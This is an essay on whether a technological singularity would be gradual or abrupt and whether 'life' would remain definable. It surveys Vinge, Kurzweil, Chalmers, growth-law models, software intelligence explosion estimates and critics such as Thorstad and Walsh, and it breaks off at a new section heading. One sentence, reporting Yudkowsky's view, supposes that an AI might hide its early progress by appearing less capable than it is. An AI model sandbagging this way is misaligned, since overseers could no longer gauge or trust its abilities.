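# Whether the singularity would be gradual or abrupt, and whether "life" would soon stop being definable

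## The claim that life will stop being definable, and what "gradual" and "abrupt" mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), advances so fast or so far that it transforms human affairs. Mathematicians, novelists and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and they disagree about its cause, its date and whether it would take hours or decades. Many of them expect it to upset the categories people rely on, one of which is life. Biologists, courts and ordinary speakers use different tests for life, but people can usually tell living things, such as dogs, from nonliving things, such as dishwashers.

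A strong form of the idea is that change will come faster than society can redefine its terms, so "life" will soon stop being definable. This combines a prediction about speed with a claim about definitions, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim seems plausible partly because life already has borderline cases, usually illustrated by viruses, which have some but not all of the features by which people recognise living things. Laboratories keep adding more. *How to Define Life*, an opinion article in The Scientist, lists computers that run on strands of nucleic acid, organisms with synthetic letters in their DNA, and Sophia, a humanlike robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship. Another reason is the speed of change. In a talk reported by Fortune (2023), the historian Yuval Noah Harari compared present AI to an amoeba that could become a T. rex within 10 or 20 years. Humans adapt well,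 Harari said, "but it takes time, and we don't have this time." Ten or 20 years is not an instant, but Harari's worry requires only that people take longer than that to adjust.

### Where the idea comes from

The earliest source is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of a founder of modern computing who had been his friend for 25 years. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating pace of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them" could not go on. His summary of the conversation is cautious. He wrote that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching such a point, and "as we know them" leaves room for human affairs of some other kind. Later writers have been less careful. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for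 policymakers, describes von Neumann as forecasting the singularity's arrival. Ulam's account contains nothing about definitions. The closest it comes is von Neumann's remark, one sentence before the singularity passage, that humanity's interests might change and its present scientific curiosities cease.

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) developed the remark into an argument that technology would create minds of greater than human intelligence. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described the event as a point "where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity.

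However, people can still know what kind of thing something is when their models can't predict what it will do. Vinge goes further in one place, writing that the singularity "contradicts our most deeply held notions of being", but the notion he questions is personal identity. He argues that a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and that once it has grown enough, it may feel little kinship with the mind it used to be.

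The word "singularity" probably makes the stronger claim seem more plausible. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) explains the word with the function y = 1/x. As x approaches zero, y passes every finite bound, and at zero the division is "undefined", meaning that the function assigns no value to that input and more time would not supply one. Readers may be tempted to apply "undefined" to concepts in the same sense. In *There is no singularity*, Elias objects to a similar move by Vinge, arguing that scientists often discard models because a simpler or more accurate one turns up, which is a much weaker condition than a true singularity. Vinge (2005) came close to conceding the point in the slides for a talk, describing a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, though not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

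Kurzweil's own definition is milder than the metaphor. He describes a future period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly alters human life, and that will "transform the concepts" by which people make sense of their lives, business models and death among them. Under this definition, the concepts change but still exist. Two pages later he goes further and predicts that no distinction will remain between human and machine. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006), a magazine article, extends this to the biological and the mechanical, which comes close to the claim that life will stop being definable. But in the same article he writes that the coming revolution will "force us to reconsider the very definition of human", and then argues that machine intelligence should count as human because it derives entirely from human-machine civilisation and will rest partly on a man-made version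 of the brain. Many readers will find that rule too generous, but it is still a rule for deciding what counts as human.

Harari has used stronger language. A profile on the Canadian Friends of the Hebrew University website quotes his book *Sapiens* on a possible new singularity at which the basic concepts people live by, such as "me, you, men, women, love and hate", would "become irrelevant". *An Evolutionary Singularity*, in ACM Ubiquity, paraphrases him as saying that whatever happens afterwards will be meaningless to us. But a concept can become irrelevant and still be definable, as with "vassal", a word hardly anyone now has a use for.

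The biologist Michael Levin comes closest to claiming that life will stop being definable. His essay *Machine Life*, online by April 2023, lists the contrasts that once separated living beings from machines. Machines came from factories, their designers understood them, and they did the same thing over and over without preferences or an inner perspective. Living things came from other living things and, further back, from evolution; they learned, adapted and wanted things. Levin writes that these familiar criteria "will not survive the next couple of decades". He calls for "fair, up-to-date" definitions to replace them, and concludes that living things are machines of a remarkable and morally important sort.

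So the strong wording goes further than most of these writers do. They make related claims about models, selves, meanings and criteria. Kurzweil and Levin come closest to saying that the line between life and machine will vanish, but both propose something to replace the old concepts.

### Three schools of singularity thought

Writers also mean different things by "singularity", and the claim about life is based on several of these meanings. The usual reference is still an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in which he sorted the literature into schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

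Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive. Kurzweil makes such predictions. He holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

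Vinge's school, which Yudkowsky calls the Event Horizon, is about unpredictability. Its core claim is that minds better than ours will make the future stranger than any new gadgets could. In the strong version, nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as intelligent, so the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable.

The intelligence explosion is the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, which then improves AI further. The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. In Yudkowsky's strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and progress starts to run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. The more recent *Three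 Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, divides the loop by how long each kind of improvement takes to feed back into it. Better software feeds back soonest, and new chip factories take longest.

Yudkowsky's main observation was that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Anyone who extends today's curves to 2099 assumes both that the future after superhuman AI is predictable and that superhuman AI will not speed the curves up. The claim that life will soon stop being definable has the same problem. The "soon" usually depends on smooth curves, but the claim also relies on unpredictability to conclude that new entities will not fit our categories, and on an intelligence explosion to conclude that nobody will have time to respond. If the curves were smooth and datable, the people who write definitions could plan ahead.

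Unpredictability also supports the claim less than it seems to. Yudkowsky points out that to predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, you would have to play at its level. But a spectator who can't predict its moves can still see that it is playing chess and tell legal moves from illegal ones.

Eden tried to find what all careful accounts of the singularity share and arrived at acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity. By discontinuity he means a turning point past which people can no longer understand or foresee events, a break "in our ontological and epistemological account of our existence". This definition makes some failure of concepts part of what a singularity is, so it can't also be evidence that concepts will fail. Eden cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but not the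 discontinuity, and sees no reason to rank this step above earlier arrivals of complex systems in cosmic history.

### Four things "abrupt" can mean

In the accounts Eden surveyed, the turning point lasts anywhere from a few hours to several decades. Much of the argument concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Writers call takeoff fast or slow, hard or soft, and use these words to mean at least four different things.

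The plainest meaning of "abrupt" is short duration. In Vinge's 2005 talk, a hard takeoff lasts perhaps less than 100 hours, while a soft one takes years, and people may argue afterwards about when it began and ended. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts minutes, hours or days as fast and months or years as moderate. A three-year takeoff is therefore soft for Vinge and moderate for Bostrom. A workable definition for this report is that an abrupt change takes days to months, and a gradual one takes years or decades, with intermediate stages that people can observe and respond to.

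Some writers instead mean a jump above the trend. Katja Grace, who studies the history of technological progress, calls an advance discontinuous when it raises some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. This is different from how quickly change happens, because a technology can jump above its trend and then take thirty years to change anything, and a trend can steepen without a jump.

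"Abrupt" can also mean that there is little warning. Vinge compares the onset of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and suggests that it might surprise even the researchers responsible, who thought they were only adjusting some parameters. But a lack of warning can be the observer's fault. Kurzweil tells of a lake owner who sees lily pads on less than 1 percent of the water, goes on holiday, and returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead. The pads double every few days. If they double every three days, seven doublings take them from 1/128 of the lake (about 0.8 percent) to all of it in three weeks. The growth never jumps, and the owner could have foreseen the result by counting doublings instead of looking at how much open water was left.

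Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects AI progress to come with more warning than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains his view that anyone who can build something transformative today could have built a slightly worse but still impressive version a little earlier. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano thinks it will double over a four-year period before it ever doubles in a single year.

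The last sense concerns where the change happens. Yudkowsky argued for a sudden ascent driven by self-improvement in one place, while the economist Robin Hanson argued for a more gradual process spread across many. Both eventually expect very fast change, according to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers. The difference matters in practice for definitions because if many firms and laboratories produce the new kinds of thing, judges, biologists and the public meet awkward cases early and often. If a single project produces them, its staff may be the only people who see the intermediate stages.

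The same change can be abrupt in one sense and gradual in another. *Generative adversarial networks*, pairs of neural networks that learn to produce realistic images, improved enormously within a few years, which is quick compared with a human lifetime. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* uses them to show that fast change can be continuous, because each paper made minor improvements on the last and added computing power, and no project leapt far ahead of the others.

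Readers of that post raised AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat professional players at the board game Go, as a counterexample. It looked like one project leaping ahead, and one leading Go programmer had thought the milestone was a decade away. But another, Hiroshi Yamashita, had extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by only one year. Whether AlphaGo was a jump depends a good deal on whose projection it is compared with, and on whether that projection accounts for the money DeepMind spent.

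Calling a continuous takeoff "slow" is confusing. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date, because people would use AI for AI research throughout and not only at the end. Christiano's "slow" takeoff also involves growth that keeps getting faster. Evidence that progress is smooth therefore does not by itself show that society will have time to adapt.

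### The argument in numbered premises

Put in order, the case for the strong claim runs like this:

1. A singularity is near, and it will be abrupt.
2. It will produce things that the category "life" cannot sort.
3. Redefining the category takes longer than the change does.
4. Therefore life will stop being definable.

The forecast in the opening premise may not come true at all. Vinge described how it could fail, with large software projects failing, demand for better hardware disappearing, and nobody managing to automate the design work that further progress needs. In 2005 he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he still thought it the most likely future that avoids catastrophe.

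A robot that repairs itself, builds copies of itself and has acquired preferences nobody programmed would test the premise about sorting. Its origin makes it a machine on Levin's old list, but its behaviour places it with the living. People could settle this conflict by deciding which criterion matters more. Elias in effect does so in advance, proposing that technology becomes living when it stops being something others produce and begins to produce itself. Levin instead denies that "living" and "machine" exclude each other. The premise therefore requires something that people could not classify using either the old list or these replacements.

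The premise about time depends on whether the change takes less time than the redefinition lag, which is the time between the appearance of a case that the old category doesn't cover and the adoption of a standard that does. A society with a thirty-year lag would fall behind Harari's ten-to-twenty-year transformation, which is gradual by any of the scales above, while a society with a one-week lag would keep up with a singularity that took a month. Showing that the singularity will be gradual or abrupt therefore does not settle the claim. Of the four senses of "abrupt", short duration affects this comparison most directly. Warning also matters, because people who see the hard cases coming can start work before they arrive. A jump off the trend matters only to the extent that it shortens the change or the warning.

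What follows if all three premises are true depends on what "stops being definable" means, and the phrase covers three quite different outcomes.

The claim that life will stop being definable might mean only that people dispute the definition, which they already do without a singularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a continuing debate over the nature of life and a recent countertrend of scepticism about whether definitions of life are worth having. This debate isn't evidence that a more serious problem with defining life is coming.

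The claim might mean that society will have no accepted definition of life for a time. This is the reading the premises support. New things arrive that the old test can't usefully classify, and courts, ethics boards and biologists have to act before they have agreed on a new test. This period could do real harm. It would end when they adopted a standard, but it might last indefinitely if new cases they couldn't classify kept appearing before they could adopt one.

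The claim might also mean that life is undefinable in principle, so that no rule or standard could sort the cases well enough for any stated purpose. Speed doesn't affect whether such a rule exists. If a rule could separate the living from the non-living among the things that exist in 2100, it could do so whether those things took a century or a weekend to appear. Inferring undefinability in principle from a shortage of time depends on the further premise that a term is definable only once society has defined it. There is little reason to accept that premise, since a beetle can be describable before any zoologist has described it.

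## Theoretical models of a gradual or an abrupt singularity

The case for an abrupt singularity usually begins with I. J. Good's argument that a machine cleverer than any human could design better machines, which could then do the same. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected the first such machine by 2000. He thought building it would require a better understanding of the human brain, and he offered a theory of how the brain represents memories and meanings.

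The argument includes no figures for how much better each machine would be than the last or how long each would take to build. Those two quantities determine whether the change takes days or a few centuries.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that critics could say which step they reject. In his terms, "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

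1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. War, a ban or a lack of interest could stop them.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that a close emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. Some critics deny that the brain is a digital computer. Chalmers replies that in that case engineers could build whatever other kind of mechanism it is.

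Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods of creating intelligence don't produce greater intelligence when people improve them. Sexual reproduction is one, and brain emulation may be another, because a more accurate copy of a brain would still only match the original's intelligence. Machine learning looks more promising, since researchers can improve the algorithm or run it for longer.

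Most of the dispute is about the third premise. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system that is 10 percent more intelligent can design a successor that is 10 percent better again, the gains compound. If the gains run 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, however many generations follow. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but doubts that they set in early. As evidence, he cites the fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person, which was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

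Even if the thesis is true, the singularity could still be gradual. At 10 percent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. That is about a century if each generation takes two years, but less than a year if each takes a week. To argue that it would be fast, Chalmers has to add a separate premise, that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. He also defines "soon after" as "within decades", though he thinks "within years" would be reasonable. So someone who expects a gradual singularity can accept his conclusion.

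The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a more dramatic version of the speed premise in 1985, and Yudkowsky put it concisely in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves computer programs. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. These intervals add up to four years, so speed would exceed any finite limit within that time. Chalmers notes that physical limits would keep speed finite, but sees no reason to think those limits are anywhere near human speed.

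### One growth law with three outcomes

A single equation covers compounding, fizzling and runaway growth:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is the level of AI, dI/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the pace at the start. The exponent p sets how strongly a higher level speeds up further progress. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) uses the same law with different letters.

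When p is below 1, the level keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p equals 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays constant. When p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The doubling times then shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. If I starts at 1, that date is 1/(k(p − 1)) years away. Solomonoff's case of researchers who keep getting faster corresponds to p = 2, where each doubling takes half as long as the last.

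Suppose I is 1 at the start and k is 0.5 a year.

| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After a year the three curves are within about 14 percent of each other, and most measures of AI are too imprecise to tell them apart. Nobody knows k in advance either. An exponential curve with k = 0.575 also reaches 1.78 after one year, but only 10 after four years. Kendiukhov points out that whatever function links the designer's intelligence to the rate of progress, some value of k will make it fit the present growth rate, so we cannot tell from that rate which function is right.

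Successive doubling times are more informative. With p = 1.5, the first three doublings take roughly 14, 10 and 7 months, whereas with p = 1 they take almost 17 months each. But by the time an observer has waited for the third doubling to confirm the pattern, 31 of the 48 months have passed. The warning is shorter still in a model of Nick Bostrom's that the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In that model, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

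The growth law can change over time. In Kendiukhov's basic model, growth is exponential while humans do the engineering, and p becomes 2 when AI reaches human level and takes over. If AI starts a hundred times below human level and doubles every 18 months, it needs about ten years to catch up and a little over two more to reach the singularity. Kendiukhov offers these figures as an illustration, since they use processor speed as a stand-in for intelligence. He expects a more gradual handover in practice, so observers could see growth begin to curve upward on a logarithmic chart before AI reached human level.

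Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. Kendiukhov shows that if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, the result is a double exponential, which is finite at every date. Accelerating growth is therefore not enough to conclude that growth will become infinite in finite time.

A further difficulty is that p depends on how one measures intelligence. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Hyperbolic growth that reaches infinity in year four still does so on a logarithmic scale, but it stays finite on a scale with a maximum. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives the example of a chess program whose skill I rises steadily towards perfect play at I = 1. Measured as 1/(1 − I), the same program's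 skill explodes. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, since a program just short of perfection is not infinitely worse than a perfect one.

### Returns to software research

One way round the problem of scale is to measure AI by how much research it can do. Eth and Davidson (2025) do this in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for Forethought. They assume that AI systems can do all AI research and that the stock of computer chips then stops growing. Any further progress has to come from software, which for them includes algorithms, training methods and data. They count software as having doubled when it raises the AI's research output as much as running twice as many copies on the same chips would.

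Their toy model starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. Easy discoveries run out, so each doubling needs more papers than the last. If the requirement triples each time, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that, and progress keeps slowing. If the requirement grows by only half each time, the second doubling needs three papers and takes six weeks, and the doublings converge on a date eight months after the start. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

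Eth and Davidson summarise this contest in a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r at 3, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. With r at 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. Progress that is slowing down could therefore still look abrupt during its first year.

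Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research by comparing software progress with the growth in human effort. For computer vision, the research group Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers and estimated r at 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for improvements that efficiency figures miss, Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4. They then lowered this to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, while the researchers in their scenario would not. They give a 30 to 60 percent chance that a software explosion would follow if the chip supply stayed fixed and people did not intervene.

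A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), estimates a median r of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch's 1.4 and double it because better training also makes models more capable. They raise it to 4 to account for later refinements to trained models. Then they reduce it to 3 for the lack of new chips, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. Several of these steps are educated guesses, and a modest change to one of them would move the median below 1.

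The equations also connect r to the growth law. Software progress depends on labour raised to an exponent that combines two kinds of diminishing return: researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and extra thinking is of limited use without extra experiments. At the median values, this exponent is 0.3. A second exponent, for how much harder improvements become as software gets better, is 0.3 divided by r, or 0.25. Together these give p = 1 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 1.05. p is above 1 exactly when r is. At p = 1.05, growth is only just hyperbolic, and each doubling takes about 97 percent as long as the last.

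In the median case, then, progress gains most of its speed as soon as AI replaces human researchers. Davidson and Houlden assume that each human researcher is replaced by 30 equally able AI researchers that think 30 times faster, and that this makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Software has recently doubled about every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would mean a doubling about every 11 days.

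They also let r fall as software approaches the maximum efficiency possible on the chips. They put that limit at between 10^6 and 10^16 times the efficiency of the first fully automated researchers, but admit that this range involves a lot of guesswork. They think it about 60 percent likely that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into one year, about 40 percent likely that three years' progress would fit into four months, and about 20 percent likely that ten years' progress would fit into one year.

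Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", and the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, it supports a position between the usual gradual and abrupt ones. In the model, a burst lasting months is quite likely if AI can do all the research and nobody slows it down, but a transition lasting hours or days is implausible without some new kind of AI. The burst would consist of ordinary improvements arriving faster, without a jump from one kind of system to another.

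### Experiments, training runs and factories

These forecasts are sensitive to anything in the loop that AI can't speed up. Thorstad, drawing on the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, gives the example of an algorithm that spends nine-tenths of its time on steps that can be made faster and one-tenth on steps that can't. Improving the faster steps can never make the whole algorithm more than ten times faster.

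Software researchers would first run short of computing power for experiments. If an AI company had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, each researcher would have very few chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need, and that researchers can often learn about large systems from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems that had used less than a thousandth of the computing power. With abundant labour, a company could also catch bugs before running an experiment and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. But if the best systems get much larger, tiny experiments may reveal less about them.

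The two papers' optimistic conclusions depend heavily on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra labour always helps, but with diminishing returns, so that 900 times as much labour makes progress about 15 times as fast. If labour and computing power were harder to substitute for each other than they assume, the speed of progress would have a limit that no number of researchers could raise without more chips. They call this assumption important, and it is probably the one sceptics should challenge most.

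Training a new model also takes time, often months for the largest. This would limit the loop if every run took equally long, but a developer could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten later runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the one before, the total stays under 20 months no matter how many runs there are. At 75 percent, it stays under eight months. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that retraining would make the passage from automated research to superhuman AI last one to three times as long as it otherwise would. Such a delay would matter to people trying to respond, but it wouldn't turn months into decades.

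Physical production is harder to speed up. Thorstad lists what better hardware requires: mining materials, building factories and their equipment, and generating and distributing a lot of energy. New chip plants already cost billions of dollars. These steps seem unlikely to all become thousands of times faster at once, and one slow step delays the rest. Eth and Davidson's scenario avoids this problem only while software can improve without new chips, so production limits how far the process goes more than how fast it begins.

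If AI and robots could do the mining and building too, the feedback would run through the whole economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds that standard growth models often predict explosive growth by default when AI can replace human labour on most or all tasks, even after allowing for delays in investment. This is because labour is the input an economy can't easily produce more of, and AI would remove that limit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results follow trivially from "knife-edge" assumptions. Without the labour limit, output depends only on things the economy can accumulate, and it becomes infinite in finite time if doubling those things more than doubles output. The review answers that its prediction holds whether returns are constant or increasing. But constant returns correspond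 to p = 1, so an economy with them might grow very fast but would have no singular date.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on where growth happens

A central question in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson's 2008 blog debate was how much of the loop could happen inside one organisation. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Many people contributed over decades, and industrialisation didn't happen at any single moment. Yudkowsky thought that more computing power and the AI's own contributions would take a roughly human-like system to superintelligence in anything from a few hours to a few years.

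Hanson's scenario is gradual mainly in that growth would be spread out rather than local. Hutter reports that Hanson thinks another shift on the scale of the farming and industrial revolutions could make the economy double every month or even every week. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes his scenario less relevant, but the question of whether growth would be local remains.

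Yudkowsky objects to extrapolating economic trends, arguing that they reflect the speed of the people who produce them. As a thought experiment, he asked Ray Kurzweil whether minds that ran a million times faster than ours, and so did a year's thinking in 31 seconds, would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. Presumably they wouldn't, but they would need more than a millionth of that time, because the factory would not have sped up with them.

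Each side is probably right about a different part of the loop. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, software improves within a single developer, on chips the developer already has, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Hanson's. Once progress depends on new chips and power stations, the developer needs suppliers, customers and governments, and Hanson's view becomes more plausible. Even the software stage could be spread across several companies if they reached it at about the same time.

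### Christiano on whether a weaker version comes first

Paul Christiano has since become the main defender of a gradual takeoff, although he gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance. He argues that if AI systems slightly worse than those that cause extreme growth come first, the world should see a good deal of AI-driven growth beforehand. He therefore forecasts a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling.

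An economy that started from today's 25-year doublings and followed the growth law with any p between 1 and 3 would satisfy this forecast and still go to infinity at a finite date. With p = 2, the first four-year doubling would end only four years before that date. Christiano's takeoff is gradual in the sense that people would have warning of it, but they might have only a few years.

Yudkowsky doubts that people would notice even that much. In his example, an AI's underlying ability triples every year on something like an IQ scale. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. A historian who later found the right measure would draw a smooth curve through both years. Regulation could also hide the early stages, for instance by keeping self-driving cars off the roads long after they work. The AI could hide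 them too, if it had reasons to appear less capable than it was.

He also thinks that the underlying progress may jump. His main example is evolution, in which the number of neurons grew about fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons.

Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large improvements in those abilities were still available. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. Adding one makes sales leap, but few companies make that mistake. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they should find the easy gains early. Yudkowsky replies that generality is the important property. Brains that evolved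 for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics, and no earlier species had built even a fraction of a nuclear reactor. He grants that systems trained for generality should follow a somewhat different curve.

Christiano's argument seems stronger. Evolution is only one case, and a very unusual design process. Also, if half a billion years of animal evolution corresponds to the history of AI since the 1950s, the seven million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged correspond to about one year, which is brief but not instantaneous.

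Christiano applies the same point about precursors to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is "mediocre at self-improvement" will come before one that is great at it. The mediocre one will already speed up research, so the great one will arrive in a world that is already changing quickly. This is a good answer to the claim that self-improvement must begin with a jump, but the later stages could still be fast. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their model in which AI's contribution to research builds up gradually before full automation, and their main conclusion still held.

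### Thorstad's and Walsh's objections

Thorstad argues that advocates of a singularity assume growth rates they have not justified. The hypothesis needs growth to keep accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, but many things grow quickly for a while and then level off. He therefore considers it unlikely until someone produces strong evidence. He argues that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is not such evidence, because it comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, which suggests that greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability.

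Thorstad's main evidence is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. He adds that automated researchers would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

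Even if all of this is true, r can still exceed 1. Eth and Davidson cite estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending on hardware has brought five to seven doublings in computing power per dollar, though they warn that these may be somewhat too high. In semiconductors, then, ideas became much harder to find, yet returns were still well above the level needed for progress to accelerate if the researchers had improved as fast as the chips. But Eth and Davidson can't show that software returns will stay above 1 for long enough. Thorstad's insistence on sustained growth is strongest here, because the estimates of r come from a few fields over a limited period and the distance to the ceiling is largely a guess.

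Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The chess example is weaker than it looks because ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds. Still, more computing power is not the same as more intelligence, and forecasters have to specify what is growing.

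Walsh, an AI researcher, accepts that machines will surpass humans, and in 2016 he expected this to happen in 30 or 40 years. But he denies that their intelligence will grow at a runaway pace. One of his arguments, adapted from a remark by Vinge, is that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is a fair reply to people who equate processor speed with intelligence. It is weaker against Davidson and Houlden, who consider sped-up researchers that are already able to do the work and would get through a month's thinking in a day.

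Another argument, which Walsh considers among his strongest, is that a system can be good at a task without being good at improving itself. Systems that learned to recognise speech did not improve the deep learning algorithm, and any improvements to it came from people's hard work. This was true of the systems Walsh had in mind, but by 2025, as Eth and Davidson note, AI companies were using AI to write research code and generate training data. Developers are deliberately closing the gap Walsh identified, though how far they have got has to be measured.

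Walsh also warns of limits. If each gain is half the previous one, a system might never reach twice its original intelligence, and some problems are so hard that even exponential improvement does little to solve them. But a takeoff doesn't require AI to solve every hard problem, only that of building better AI. Walsh accepts that human intelligence may not be close to any limit, but reasonably adds that nobody has shown the limits to be far above it.

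### Who would notice

All these models measure progress by an outside clock. Hutter asks what the participants would experience, and imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world. If faster computers sped up the minds and their surroundings by the same factor, the inhabitants would notice no difference unless they looked out at the physical world, which would seem to slow down. If computing power grew hyperbolically, they would live through an endless future in a finite stretch of our time, and would see the outside world come almost to a halt.

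For a while, people outside the software society could record what it did and replay it in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their recorders would be too slow. What they could still detect might look like noise, because an efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from random data. Hutter doubts that outsiders would then associate what they saw with intelligence. In the extreme case, insiders would notice nothing unusual and outsiders would see only noise, so it is unclear whether anyone would have witnessed an intelligence explosion.

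The result depends on everything speeding up together. If the minds speed up and their surroundings don't, they have more time to think about each observation and probably make better decisions, but the world seems frustratingly slow to them. If the extra computing power goes into adding more minds, no individual gets faster, although the society may invent things more quickly. Hutter calls his scenarios caricatures and expects a real software world to contain a mixture of faster and slower minds. Any biological humans would be among the slowest, so a society's ability to keep up with its own changes would depend partly on which of its members had that job.

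## The historical record of growth and technological jumps

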